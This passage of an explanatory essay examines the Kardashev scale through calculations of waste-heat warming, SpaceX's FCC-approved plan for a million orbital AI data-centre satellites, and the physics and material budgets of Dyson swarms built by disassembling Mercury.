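Even the mid-century forecasts available to Kardashev were far off. According to *Kardashev's Conundrum*, his 1964 paper also mentions a projection by the American engineer Palmer Putnam that energy use would grow by 3% to 4% a year over the next sixty years. That would have multiplied energy use by 6 to 10, but the actual increase was about fourfold. Kardashev's own figure of 1% a year would have meant less than a doubling.

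### The warming from 10^16 watts

However fast energy use grows, the heat it produces has to leave the planet. Humanity uses 1.9 × 10^13 watts, which is 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over the Earth's surface area of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, about 70 times as much, so waste heat matters little today except in large cities. If energy use reached 10^16 watts, waste heat would be 19.6 watts per square metre, about seven times what those gases trap now.

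Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the resulting warming from a simple energy balance. In a steady state, the heat entering each square metre of the surface equals the heat leaving it:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT^4

S is the sunlight arriving above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre for the Earth. The planet catches it on a disc and spreads it over a sphere with four times the disc's area, which explains the division by 4. A is the fraction that the planet reflects, about 0.3, and Q is the waste heat. On the right is the radiation law for a surface at temperature T, multiplied by a factor τ for the part of the radiation that the atmosphere lets out. With no waste heat, the temperature is T0, about 288 K or 15 °C. The warming ΔT then follows from

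ΔT = T0 × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

The τ cancels, and for the Earth S(1 − A)/4 is 238 watts per square metre, so waste heat of 19.6 watts per square metre adds 8.2% to the heat that the surface has to shed. Temperature rises with the fourth root of that heat. The fourth root of 1.082 is 1.020, so a surface at 288 K warms by 2.0%, or 5.8 °C. Using 255 K, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space, gives 5.1 °C.

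Both figures leave out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Doubling carbon dioxide traps a little under 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this causes about 3 °C of warming once such feedbacks have acted. At that ratio, 19.6 watts per square metre would cause around 15 °C. The ratio may not hold for so large a change, but the warming would probably still be well above 5.8 °C. Balbi and Lingam also treat their formula as an underestimate because it leaves out feedbacks. When they applied it to a published simulation of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in the simulation.

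Balbi and Lingam identify several levels of warming that would endanger life. The table lists the power that would cause each one on Earth, found by solving their formula for power and leaving out feedbacks.

| Warming | Expected effect | Waste heat per m² | Total power | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Ecosystems collapse worldwide, according to one set of models | 20 W | 1.0 × 10^16 W | 1.00 |
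| 12 °C | Large regions become too hot for humans and most other mammals | 42 W | 2.2 × 10^16 W | 1.03 |
| 42 °C | Water vapour rises high into the atmosphere and the planet starts to lose its oceans | 172 W | 8.8 × 10^16 W | 1.09 |

Sagan's round figure for Type I therefore falls, by coincidence, almost exactly on the first danger level. Less than a tenfold increase in power, or 0.09 on the scale, separates that level from the loss of the oceans.

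Balbi and Lingam start their calculation in 1800, when humanity used about 6,000 terawatt-hours a year, and assume energy use grows at a steady rate. At 1% a year, it reaches the first danger level after some 960 years, and at 2% in about half that time. They conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by about 1% a year makes its planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. Even if engineers cut the waste heat from every process by 90%, growth of 2.14% a year would cancel the improvement in 108 years.

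One of their results contradicts their own formula for warming. They imagine a planet at the cold outer edge of its star's habitable zone, the range of distances at which liquid water can exist on the surface, and assume that waste heat makes up the whole difference between the starlight there and at the hot inner edge. For stars of various temperatures they report a maximum K of 0.85 to 0.9, which would mean that no civilisation could reach Type I without leaving its planet. But a K of 0.9 is 10^15 watts, or about 2 watts per square metre on an Earth-sized planet, which their formula converts into only 0.6 °C of warming.

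The cause appears to be a unit error. For the Sun, the starlight at the two edges differs by about two-thirds of the sunlight Earth receives. Putting 0.66 into the paper's equation for the maximum gives the reported K of 0.85. Expressing the same difference as 900 watts per square metre gives 1.17, and dividing by four to spread the heat over the whole sphere lowers this to 1.11. The corrected ceiling is close to the last row of the table and would let a planet-bound civilisation exceed 10^16 watts, but only on a planet that started much colder than Earth.

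Nachtrieb and Smith set an even higher limit, at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100 °C. By their formula, this takes 4.4 × 10^17 watts. Mammals would have died out long before then, and the planet would already be losing its oceans. The formula also leaves out the natural greenhouse effect, so it starts from a surface temperature of 255 K instead of the real 288 K. Starting from 288 K halves the power needed, but at 15% annual growth we would reach the limit only five years sooner, in 62 years instead of 67.

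### Sunlight, beamed power and shade

All of these figures assume that the energy comes from fuel or fusion, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up. Sunlight is different because the Earth absorbs most of it anyway. If a panel turns some of that light into electricity and a machine turns the electricity into heat, the planet receives the same energy as before by a longer route. The extra heat comes only from light that the ground used to reflect and the panel now absorbs. Balbi and Lingam write this as

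Q = P × (A − a) / (1 − a)

where a is the fraction that the panels reflect and P is now the power per square metre of the planet's surface. For perfectly black panels that turn all the light into electricity, the extra heat is 30% of the power produced. Supplying 10^16 watts this way would warm the Earth by about 1.8 °C before feedbacks, compared with 5.8 °C for fusion.

Real panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity, so they have to absorb five times as much light as the formula assumes. How much heat they add to the planet depends heavily on the surface they cover. Suppose a panel reflects 5% of the light and turns 20% into electricity. On pale desert sand that reflects 35%, it absorbs an extra 30% of the sunlight. It therefore adds more heat than a fusion plant that supplied the same power with no losses. On dark ocean that reflects 6%, the extra heat is about a twentieth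 of the electricity.

Space would also limit solar power. Sunlight at ground level averages about 185 watts per square metre over day and night and all latitudes, so a panel with 20% efficiency produces about 37 watts per square metre. To produce 10^16 watts, such panels would have to cover more than half of the Earth's surface, nearly twice its land area.

Collectors in orbit avoid the shortage of space on the ground, but any power they beam down to the surface still warms the Earth. That energy would otherwise have missed the planet, so it adds as much heat as the same power from fusion would.

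The heat limit is not absolute, because a civilisation could make room for its own heat by reducing the sunlight that reaches its planet. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere, sunshades in space and even moving the planet to a wider orbit. To cancel the 19.6 watts per square metre of a fusion-powered Type I civilisation, a shade would have to remove 8.2% of the sunlight. It would have to work for as long as the civilisation kept using so much energy, because the warming would return soon after the shade failed. Farms, forests and solar panels would also get less light.

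How much a Type I civilisation would heat its own planet depends on the definition of Type I. Humanity passed Kardashev's figure of 4 × 10^12 watts decades ago, and waste heat at that level is harmless. At Sagan's 10^16 watts, a civilisation running on fusion would warm its planet by at least 5 or 6 °C, and probably much more, unless it shaded the planet. Using fusion to produce as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight would warm the surface by about 70 °C. Collecting all that sunlight with perfect panels instead would still warm it by 27 °C, because the planet would no longer reflect any light.

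A civilisation willing to accept one degree of warming from its waste heat could use about 1.7 × 10^15 watts from fuel or fusion. That is ninety times what humanity uses now and corresponds to a K of 0.92. Climate feedbacks would reduce that limit by more than half. At the historical growth rate, humanity would reach even the higher limit in about 210 years. After that, it would have to stop increasing its use of fuel and fusion, draw more of its power from sunlight that the Earth already absorbs, shade the planet, or move its most power-hungry machines into space.

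## SpaceX's plan for a million computing satellites

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to one million satellites that would use sunlight to power AI computing. The FCC licenses satellites because they use radio. In its filing, SpaceX called the plan "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", as quoted in *SpaceX seeks FCC nod to build data center constellation in space* (Pashankar and Grush, 2026).

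The satellites would fly in thin shells between 500 and 2,000 km up, according to the FCC's February notice *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). They would pass data by laser to one another and to Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet satellites. Some would use orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, and others sun-synchronous orbits, which keep the same angle to the Sun all year. A sun-synchronous satellite that follows the line between day and night gets almost constant sunlight.

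The FCC cited Kardashev's 1964 paper in a footnote to explain the term. When it later approved the plan, in November, it said the project promised to bring humanity closer to Type II, as Imperatrice (2026) reports in *Civilisation de Kardachev de type II*.

### What the FCC approved

The FCC's order of 25 November 2026 granted part of the application and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). The approved shells lie between 500 and 1,002 km, about half the height SpaceX had asked for. SpaceX may use radio only in emergencies and as a backup for the lasers. It must not interfere with other users, and it gets no protection from their interference.

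SpaceX had also asked the FCC to exempt it from deployment deadlines, but the order sets four. Marcia Smith (2026) lists them in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The last column shows the average launch rate needed between one deadline and the next.

| Deadline | Satellites in orbit | Launches needed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 satellites a day |
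| November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 satellites a day |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 satellites a day |

By March 2026 SpaceX had launched a little over 10,000 Starlink satellites. At the rate in the last row, it would launch that many every 15 days. The table also leaves out replacements. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch about 550 a day to keep a million in orbit. It is counting on Starship, its large reusable rocket, which was still making test flights in November 2026 (photograph in Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026).

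### Debris, telescopes and the atmosphere

Amazon and the satellite operator Viasat, both competitors of SpaceX, opposed the plan because of the risk of collisions. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) includes an example layout in which 44 orbits would each hold more than 11,000 satellites in single file. Each orbit is about 45,000 km long, so neighbouring satellites would be about 4 km apart, a distance they would cover in roughly half a second.

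SpaceX replied that its system would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km in altitude. It calculated this figure correctly, by drawing a tube one kilometre wide around each of the layout's 1,544 orbits and adding up the volumes. But the figure would be the same whether each orbit held one satellite or a hundred thousand, so it is a poor measure of collision risk.

That risk depends heavily on how many satellites fail and can no longer steer. SpaceX has a good record, with only one inactive satellite in orbit in March. But most Starlinks fly at about 550 km or lower, where the thin air drags a dead satellite down within a few years. Near 1,000 km a dead satellite can stay up for centuries, so the same failure rate would leave far more wreckage. SpaceX plans to release new satellites at low altitudes first, so that faulty ones never climb to the higher orbits. This would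 help with early failures but not with satellites that break down after years of service.

Astronomers object that the satellites would spoil their images. SpaceX aims to keep each one fainter than magnitude 7, just too faint for most people to see without a telescope. According to Space.com's *SpaceX plan for 1 million orbiting AI data centers could ruin astronomy*, the company has dimmed its newer Starlinks almost to the recommended limit, but they still leave streaks in telescope images, and the new plan would put about a hundred times as many satellites in the sky. Each would also glow in the infrared, because it must radiate waste heat. SpaceX acknowledged that infrared telescopes can detect this glow and that there is no widely accepted standard for it.

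The American Astronomical Society told the FCC that SpaceX's reply resolved none of its concerns about federally funded observatories. After the approval, the society said it was "disheartened and dismayed". Marcia Smith reports that the FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The society responded that no other licensing agency can take those effects into account.

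If each satellite lasted five years, about 550 a day would burn up in the upper atmosphere, and SpaceX accepts that scientists do not fully understand the effects. The Secure World Foundation, which specialises in the sustainable use of space, asked for a technical review that would cover them. SpaceX argued that US environmental law excludes activities whose effects fall entirely outside the country, but the burning satellites would release metal vapour above the United States as well as everywhere else. SpaceX promised to start with far fewer satellites than the maximum and to measure the effects before expanding.

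### How much power a million satellites would use

Suppose each satellite supplied its computers with 100 kilowatts. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square metre, so solar cells that turn a quarter of it into electricity would need an area of

100,000 / (1,361 × 0.25) = 294 m²

A strip 72 metres long and about 4 metres wide would be enough for 100 kilowatts. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) lists the satellites as 70 to 75 metres in size, so 100 kilowatts is a reasonable figure.

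A million such satellites would use 10^11 watts, 1.8 times the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2025. A civilisation that used only this much power would have a K of 0.50. But 10^11 watts is only 0.5% of humanity's energy use, and adding it to the total would raise humanity's K by 0.0002. The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^15 times the power the satellites would use.

Even if each satellite were a solid square of solar cells 75 metres on a side, a million of them would catch 7.7 × 10^12 watts of sunlight. If the cells converted all of it to electricity, they would still produce less than half of the power humanity already uses.

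The advantage of orbit is stronger, steadier sunlight. CNN's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers* (2026) cites Google's estimate that a panel in orbit can generate up to eight times as much power as one on the ground. That is about right, since sunlight in orbit provides 1,361 watts per square metre, 7.4 times the ground-level average of 185. A panel in orbit would generate closer to five times as much as one in a sunny desert.

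In SpaceX's example layout, half of the satellites fly in orbits tilted 30 degrees and would spend roughly a quarter to a third of each circuit in the Earth's shadow. They would need batteries or have to pause their work during that time.

### Cooling one megawatt

Marcia Smith writes that data centres in orbit need no cooling water because space is so cold. The cold helps, but a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it, so pumps or heat pipes have to carry heat from the chips to a radiator.

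Take a flat radiator at 330 K (57 °C), a plausible temperature for the coolant leaving a rack of chips. An ideal surface at that temperature sheds 672 watts per square metre. A real one with 90% of the ideal emission sheds 605, or 1,210 from its two faces together. If the radiator stays edge-on to the Sun, it absorbs almost no sunlight, but the warm Earth below still adds about 50 watts to each face. This leaves 1,110 watts for each square metre of radiator, so one megawatt needs

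1,000,000 / 1,110 = 900 m²

or a square 30 metres on a side. At 350 K the area falls to about 700 square metres, and at 300 K it rises to about 1,380.

The solar cells for the same megawatt would cover about 2,900 square metres, three times as much as the radiator. Cooling adds weight and plumbing, but it does not rule the plan out. A satellite with 100 kilowatts of computers would need 90 square metres of radiator, and the whole fleet of a million would need 90 square kilometres.

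### What has flown, and Google's alternative

In November 2025, the company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in AI data centres. The satellite trained a small language model and ran Gemma, one of Google's open models. This showed that a modern AI chip can work in orbit, but one H100 draws at most about 700 watts, less than a hundredth of the 100 kilowatts assumed above. Starcloud has since applied to launch up to 88,000 satellites, and the American Astronomical Society (2026) has filed comments on that plan too. According to Marcia Smith, the Secure World Foundation lists nine companies with plans for data centres in orbit, five of them American. The FCC has so far approved only SpaceX's plan.

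Google has a similar plan called Project Suncatcher, which IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites* mentions among related projects. Google announced it in November 2025 and planned to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027. The project's example design is a cluster of 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 km, all within a kilometre of the cluster's centre.

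The satellites fly so close together because lasers connect them. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a nearby receiver catches more of its light and can accept more data per second. Training a large AI model means exchanging huge amounts of data between thousands of chips, and links between distant satellites would slow this down. Answering users' questions is easier to divide up, since one satellite could handle a whole request. The fleet SpaceX proposes, spread around the planet, is therefore better suited to answering questions than to training.

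### Whether computing in orbit pays

In January 2026 Musk said that space would be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three at the latest". A rough calculation shows what this would take. Free sunlight saves the cost of electricity, and at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt used continuously for five years costs

0.08 × 8,760 × 5 = $3,500

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. If the satellite weighs m kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies, the saving covers the launch only if the price per kilogram is below 3,500/m dollars. For a light satellite of 10 kg per kilowatt, that is $350 per kilogram. For one of 30 kg per kilowatt, it is about $117.

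Customers today pay well over a thousand dollars per kilogram to launch. Google has estimated that the price could fall below $200 by the mid-2030s if it keeps dropping as rockets fly more often. At $200, only the lighter satellite would pass the test, so the outcome depends heavily on how light SpaceX can make the solar cells, radiators and structure.

The calculation leaves out costs on both sides. A satellite is more expensive to build than a building full of server racks, nobody can visit it to replace a failed chip, and radiation damages its electronics. But a data centre on the ground needs land, buildings and cooling equipment, and its owner may wait years for a grid connection, earning nothing from it in the meantime. Because chips are now so expensive, avoiding that delay could be worth more than free electricity.

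SpaceX's plans suggest that the ground will remain competitive for some time. Musk said in the autumn that the company could add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity on the ground in 2027, according to EconoTimes. Matching that in orbit would take 100,000 satellites at 100 kilowatts each, which is the number the FCC requires by the end of 2035. SpaceX may move much faster than the FCC's deadlines, but Musk's timeline of two or three years looks very optimistic while the company's rocket is still in testing.

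### Why Earth orbit cannot lead to Type II

Even a very profitable fleet would not bring humanity close to Type II, because so little of the Sun's light passes near the Earth. A complete shell of collectors at a distance r from the Earth's centre catches the light that falls on a disc of area πr². Sunlight spreads out as Kardashev's radio signals do, over an area of 4πd² at the Earth's distance d from the Sun. The shell therefore catches a fraction

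f = πr² / (4πd²) = (r / 2d)²

of the Sun's output. For a shell 2,000 km up, r is 8,371 km and d is 150 million km, so f is 7.8 × 10^-10, less than a billionth.

| Complete shell around the Earth | Sunlight caught | Share of the Sun's output | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,002 km up, the highest the FCC approved | 2.3 × 10^17 W | 1 part in 1.6 billion | 1.14 |
| 2,000 km up, the highest SpaceX requested | 3.0 × 10^17 W | 1 part in 1.3 billion | 1.15 |
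| 35,786 km up, where television satellites fly | 7.6 × 10^18 W | 1 part in 50 million | 1.29 |
| 1.5 million km out, where the Sun's gravity takes over | 9.6 × 10^21 W | 1 part in 40,000 | 1.60 |

The last row is the limit for anything that orbits the Earth. These figures also assume that people would accept a shell that blocks all their sunlight. A fleet below 2,000 km that didn't block any sunlight headed for the Earth could catch at most 1.3 × 10^17 watts. Cells with 25% efficiency would convert this to about 3 × 10^16 watts of electricity, three times Sagan's value for Type I. SpaceX could more accurately have called its plan a first step towards Type I, although reaching 10^16 watts would take a hundred billion of its satellites.

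A fleet that large would still face the heat limit. To produce 10^16 watts of electricity, its cells would have to absorb 4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight, all of which would end up as heat. From 1,000 km up, the Earth fills about a quarter of the sky, so if the satellites radiated evenly in all directions, roughly 10^16 watts would reach the planet. Fusion plants on the ground would add as much heat if they produced the same electricity. Engineers could reduce the heat reaching the Earth by turning the satellites' hot surfaces away from it or by using higher orbits. For the million satellites SpaceX has proposed, the effect is far too small to matter.

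SpaceX called its plan a first step. Suppose the fleet doubled every two years, as the FCC's schedule requires between 2038 and 2040. It would need 50 doublings to catch all the Sun's light. After about 18 doublings, or 36 years, it would be catching all the sunlight that satellites below 2,000 km can catch without shading the Earth, so the other 32 doublings would have to happen elsewhere.

SpaceX would learn skills that a later project could use, such as mass-producing solar collectors and running a million machines with little human help. But its satellites would be too heavy to serve as a good model. If each weighed one tonne, enough of them to catch all the Sun's light at the Earth's distance would weigh about a sixth as much as the Earth. A Type II civilisation would need much lighter collectors in orbit around the Sun, and would have to build most of them from material that wasn't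 launched from Earth.

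## A swarm of collectors around the Sun

Wright notes that Freeman Dyson credited Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker* with the idea of surrounding a star with solar collectors. In 1960, four years before Kardashev's paper, Dyson asked in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* what astronomers might see if a civilisation grew until it was using all the matter and energy within its reach. For the solar system, he took Jupiter as the supply of matter and the Sun as the supply of energy. He put humanity's power use at 10^13 watts, a generous figure for the time. At 1% growth a year, it would take about 3,100 years to go from that figure to the Sun's whole output.

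Dyson estimated that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need 10^37 joules, as much as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would form a layer 2 to 3 metres thick, which is thick enough to live on and to hold the machinery. Each square metre would have to radiate 336 watts of heat, so by the radiation law the layer's temperature would be 277 K, a little above freezing. It would glow in the infrared at wavelengths near a hundredth of a millimetre. Dyson proposed that astronomers look for this glow, and several teams have since done so.

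He wrote that he was describing what might have happened elsewhere, not predicting humanity's future. But a few lines later he said one should expect any intelligent species to surround its star within a few thousand years of industrialising. That stronger claim requires growth to continue for all that time, and his paper supports this only by appealing to population pressure. His energy and mass budgets don't depend on that claim.

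### Why a solid shell fails

Some readers pictured a solid shell, which Dyson called "mechanically impossible" in a reply later that year. Wright explains that the gravitational pulls of all parts of a uniform hollow sphere cancel inside it, so the shell and the Sun would exert no net gravitational force on each other. If a comet knocked the shell sideways, nothing would bring it back, and it would drift until one side hit the Sun. Sunlight would not centre it either. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so its light gives no net momentum to a closed shell that absorbs all of it.

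The shell would also have to carry its own weight, as a dome does. The Sun's gravity squeezes a thin shell of density ρ and radius r with a stress of

GMρ / (2r)

where G is the gravitational constant and M the Sun's mass. Thickness does not appear in the formula, because a thicker shell is stronger and heavier in the same proportion. For steel at the Earth's distance the stress is 3.5 × 10^12 pascals, more than a thousand times what the strongest steels can bear. Spinning the shell would support its equator but not its poles.

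Each collector in a swarm follows its own orbit and needs no support. A small push shifts it into a slightly different orbit around the Sun. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, a 2021 engineering study, adds the practical advantage that a swarm can start small and use power from its first collectors to produce later ones.

### Collisions

A swarm has a different weakness. To catch light going in every direction, the collectors need orbits tilted at every angle, and any two circular orbits of the same size around the Sun cross. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimates how long a collector on a random orbit would last before another hit it. For a thick swarm the time is roughly

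t = (orbital period) / (2πF)

where F is the collectors' total area as a fraction of the sphere around the star. At the Earth's distance, with F equal to 1, t is 0.16 years, or 58 days. The wreckage would then hit other collectors, and Lacki's simulations suggest that this cascade could grind the whole swarm to fragments in a little over two days. With F at 1%, the collision time is 16 years. Much sparser swarms would last longer still: *Dust to Dust* (2026) estimates about 100,000 years for a scattering of lenses around a type of double star that emits X-rays.

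Builders would plan the collectors' orbits. Lacki describes a layout safer than random orbits, with nested circular orbits whose tilt changes gradually with distance from the Sun. Neighbours travel in nearly the same direction, so any early collisions are slow. Even there, small errors build up, and over millions of years the gravity of planets can make the orbits cross. A working swarm therefore needs constant steering. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) suggests that the collectors could steer with solar sails, which use the pressure of sunlight and need no fuel. Collisions are a strong reason to doubt that an abandoned swarm would survive, but a weaker reason to doubt that a civilisation could run one, provided the steering system never failed for long.

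Very light collectors could avoid orbiting altogether. Sunlight pushes a reflector outwards while gravity pulls it in, and both forces weaken with the square of distance. The two balance at any distance if the reflector's mass per square metre is

L / (2πGMc)

where L is the Sun's output and c the speed of light. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, puts this at 1.53 grams per square metre, about a fiftieth of the weight of office paper. A collector that absorbed all the light would feel half the push and would have to be half as heavy. Hovering collectors would not cross paths at orbital speed, but a nudge would set one drifting, and close to the Sun the balance is unstable. McInnes shows that a dense cloud of them could in principle stabilise itself, because reflectors that drifted outwards would have more of the others between them and the Sun, receive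 less light and sink back.

### Shading

Collectors that pass in front of one another waste material. Suppose that their total area, divided by the area of the sphere they occupy, is τ, and that they are scattered at random. The fraction of the Sun's light they catch is then

1 − e^(−τ)

With enough collectors to cover the sphere once, τ is 1 and the swarm catches 63% of the light. Doubling the number of collectors raises this to 86%, and tripling it to 95%. To catch 99%, the collectors need a total area 4.6 times that of the sphere. Wright also expects a "complete" sphere to have several collectors, on average, in the path of each ray. Careful scheduling could reduce the overlap, but it would make the traffic harder to manage.

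### How much material

A sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun has an area of 2.8 × 10^23 square metres. A layer of silicon one centimetre thick over that area would weigh slightly more than the Earth. At Mercury's average distance, the area is 4.2 × 10^22 square metres, nearly seven times smaller, and the sunlight is nearly seven times stronger. The table's figures are for just enough material to cover the sphere once. A randomly arranged swarm would need three times as much to catch 95% of the light.

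| Layer | Distance from the Sun | Mass per m² | Total mass | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson's habitable layer | Twice the Earth's | 2,000 kg | 2 × 10^27 kg | Jupiter |
| Silicon, 1 cm | The Earth's | 23 kg | 6.6 × 10^24 kg | 1.1 Earths |
| Iron, 0.5 mm | Mercury's | 3.9 kg | 1.7 × 10^23 kg | Half of Mercury |
| Iron film, 0.001 mm | Mercury's | 7.9 g | 3.3 × 10^20 kg | 0.1% of Mercury |
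| Hovering reflectors | Mercury's | 1.5 g | 6.4 × 10^19 kg | 0.02% of Mercury |

The iron film would use about a seventh of the mass of the asteroid belt. The film only reflects light, so the swarm would also need engines to turn that light into useful power. At Mercury's distance a square metre receives about 9 kilowatts, so the film weighs less than a gram per kilowatt of sunlight. If the engines at the focus of the mirrors weighed one kilogram per kilowatt, they would total 3.8 × 10^23 kg, more than the mass of Mercury. The mass of a swarm therefore depends much more on the engines than on the film.

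Wright estimated in 2023 that humanity had put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit. Covering a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance would take about 4 × 10^17 times that area.

### Taking Mercury apart

The energy needed to pull a planet of mass M and radius R apart against its own gravity is, for uniform density,

U = 3GM² / (5R)

For Mercury this gives 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The Sun emits that much in 4,700 seconds, or about 80 minutes.

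The builders would have to start with a little power and use it to collect more. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out a schedule for this in *Eternity in six hours*, a study of how easily a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies. They calculated that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. They would collect that power with a swarm made from half of Mercury.

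Their schedule starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels receive about 9 gigawatts of sunlight and turn a third of it, 3 gigawatts, into useful power. A tenth of this power drives machines that throw rock into space, and the rest is used to break up and process the rock or is lost. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so 300 megawatts can launch 33 kg a second. Half of that is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.92 kg per square metre. The panels can therefore power the launch of enough material for a new square kilometre of collectors every 2.7 days.

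The new collectors take five years to enter service, because factories have to process the rock and the collectors have to reach their orbits before they can beam power back to the mine. By then the original panels have launched material for about another 670 square kilometres of collectors. As those collectors start work, they power more mining, and the cycle repeats. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

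Going from one square kilometre to the whole sphere takes about 55 doublings. The last collectors enter service five years after the mining ends, or about 36 years after the start, so the schedule implies a doubling every eight months on average. A simple formula shows what sets the pace. If a collector takes a time p to power the launch of its own replacement, and new collectors enter service after a delay D, the swarm's growth rate g satisfies

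g × p = e^(−gD)

| Time to launch a replacement | Delay before service | Doubling time | Time for 55 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 days | 5 years | 8.5 months | 39 years |
| 27 days | 5 years | 13.5 months | 62 years |
| 2.7 days | 50 years | 5 years | 280 years |
| 2.7 days | 6 months | 41 days | 6 years |

The first row uses Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions and gives 39 years, close to the 36 that their simulation implies. Multiplying the launch energy by ten adds 23 years, whereas multiplying the delay by ten adds about 240. Energy is plentiful in this plan, so the result depends mainly on the assumption that factories can turn any amount of rock into working collectors within five years.

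The model tracks energy but not diggers, launchers or factories, so it also makes a larger assumption, that these would multiply as fast as the collectors do. Armstrong and Sandberg assume full automation, including the automatic construction of new machines and factories. If the machines could not copy themselves, the exponential growth would stop.

### How fast machines could copy themselves

No one has built a factory that can make a complete copy of itself from raw rock. Armstrong and Sandberg point to NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon, and to living things such as the acorn, which they describe as in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. Acorns show that self-replication is physically possible, but they grow in soil, with water and air, and make nothing like a computer chip. Armstrong and Sandberg also cite a detailed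 1980 design for a self-copying space probe that would take 500 years to replicate, largely because it would gather its fusion fuel slowly.

The machines on Mercury would have to copy themselves with almost nothing supplied from Earth. If Earth had to provide even one part in a million of the swarm's mass, perhaps as special electronics, the shipments would total 1.7 × 10^17 kg, close to 90,000 times the world's yearly steel production.

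Recent estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow are for the Earth, where industry already makes nearly everything it needs. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimated that robot factories using present physical technology could copy themselves about once a year if AI did all the thinking. They thought much smaller machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

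Damon Binder, who has a doctorate in physics, reached a similar figure from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other and so show how much steel, machinery and electricity the economy needs to build more of itself. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* reports his finding that output would double roughly every year if labour were free, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. A comment posted with a copy of Moorhouse's July 2026 interview with Binder objects that the analysis shows such growth is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the tables cannot show that robots will be able to do every job in the economy.

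Robot production is growing more slowly for now. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, it doubles about every three years on average, and the supply of high-precision reducers limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. These reducers are the gearboxes that let a motor move a robot's joint slowly and accurately. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond.

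Humanity's present energy use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's output. That would take 44 years if it doubled every year, about 130 years if it doubled every three years, and about 1,430 years at the historical growth rate. Jiang and Das (2025), in *From Earthbound to Stars*, suggest that humanity might reach Type II between 3200 and 3500, but say they have no comprehensive theoretical basis for projecting that transition. The date depends far more on whether machines can build more machines without human labour than on the details of any collector.

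An economy that doubled its energy use every year could not stay on the Earth for long. After six or seven doublings from today's level, waste heat from fuel or fusion would reach the one-degree warming limit.

### Heat at the mine

Mercury would have a heat problem too. The pseudonymous blogger thequantummilkman calculated in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that if the Sun's whole output ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule needs less power than that, because by the growth formula less than 1% of the collectors would be in service when the mining ended. Those collectors would supply about 10^24 watts. If all of that became heat on the planet, the surface would still have to be at 22,000 K, far above the temperature at which the mine would vaporise.

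Much of the processing could take place in orbit, but the launchers have to be on the planet. The next table shows how long they would take to lift all of Mercury without heating its surface above a given temperature. It assumes, as the blogger does, that the launchers produce one joule of heat for every joule used to lift material.

| Surface temperature | Heat Mercury can radiate | Time to lift the planet |
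|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10^18 W | 13,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10^19 W | 840 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10^20 W | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10^21 W | 53 years |

Iron melts at about 1,800 K and boils at about 3,100 K, and hardly any known material stays solid at 4,000 K. Refrigerators would not remove the limit, since the heat must still leave the planet. Burying the heat would not work for long, because rock conducts it so slowly. The 31-year schedule looks at least several times too short, and probably hundreds of times too short if the launchers have to run at temperatures that ordinary machines can survive.

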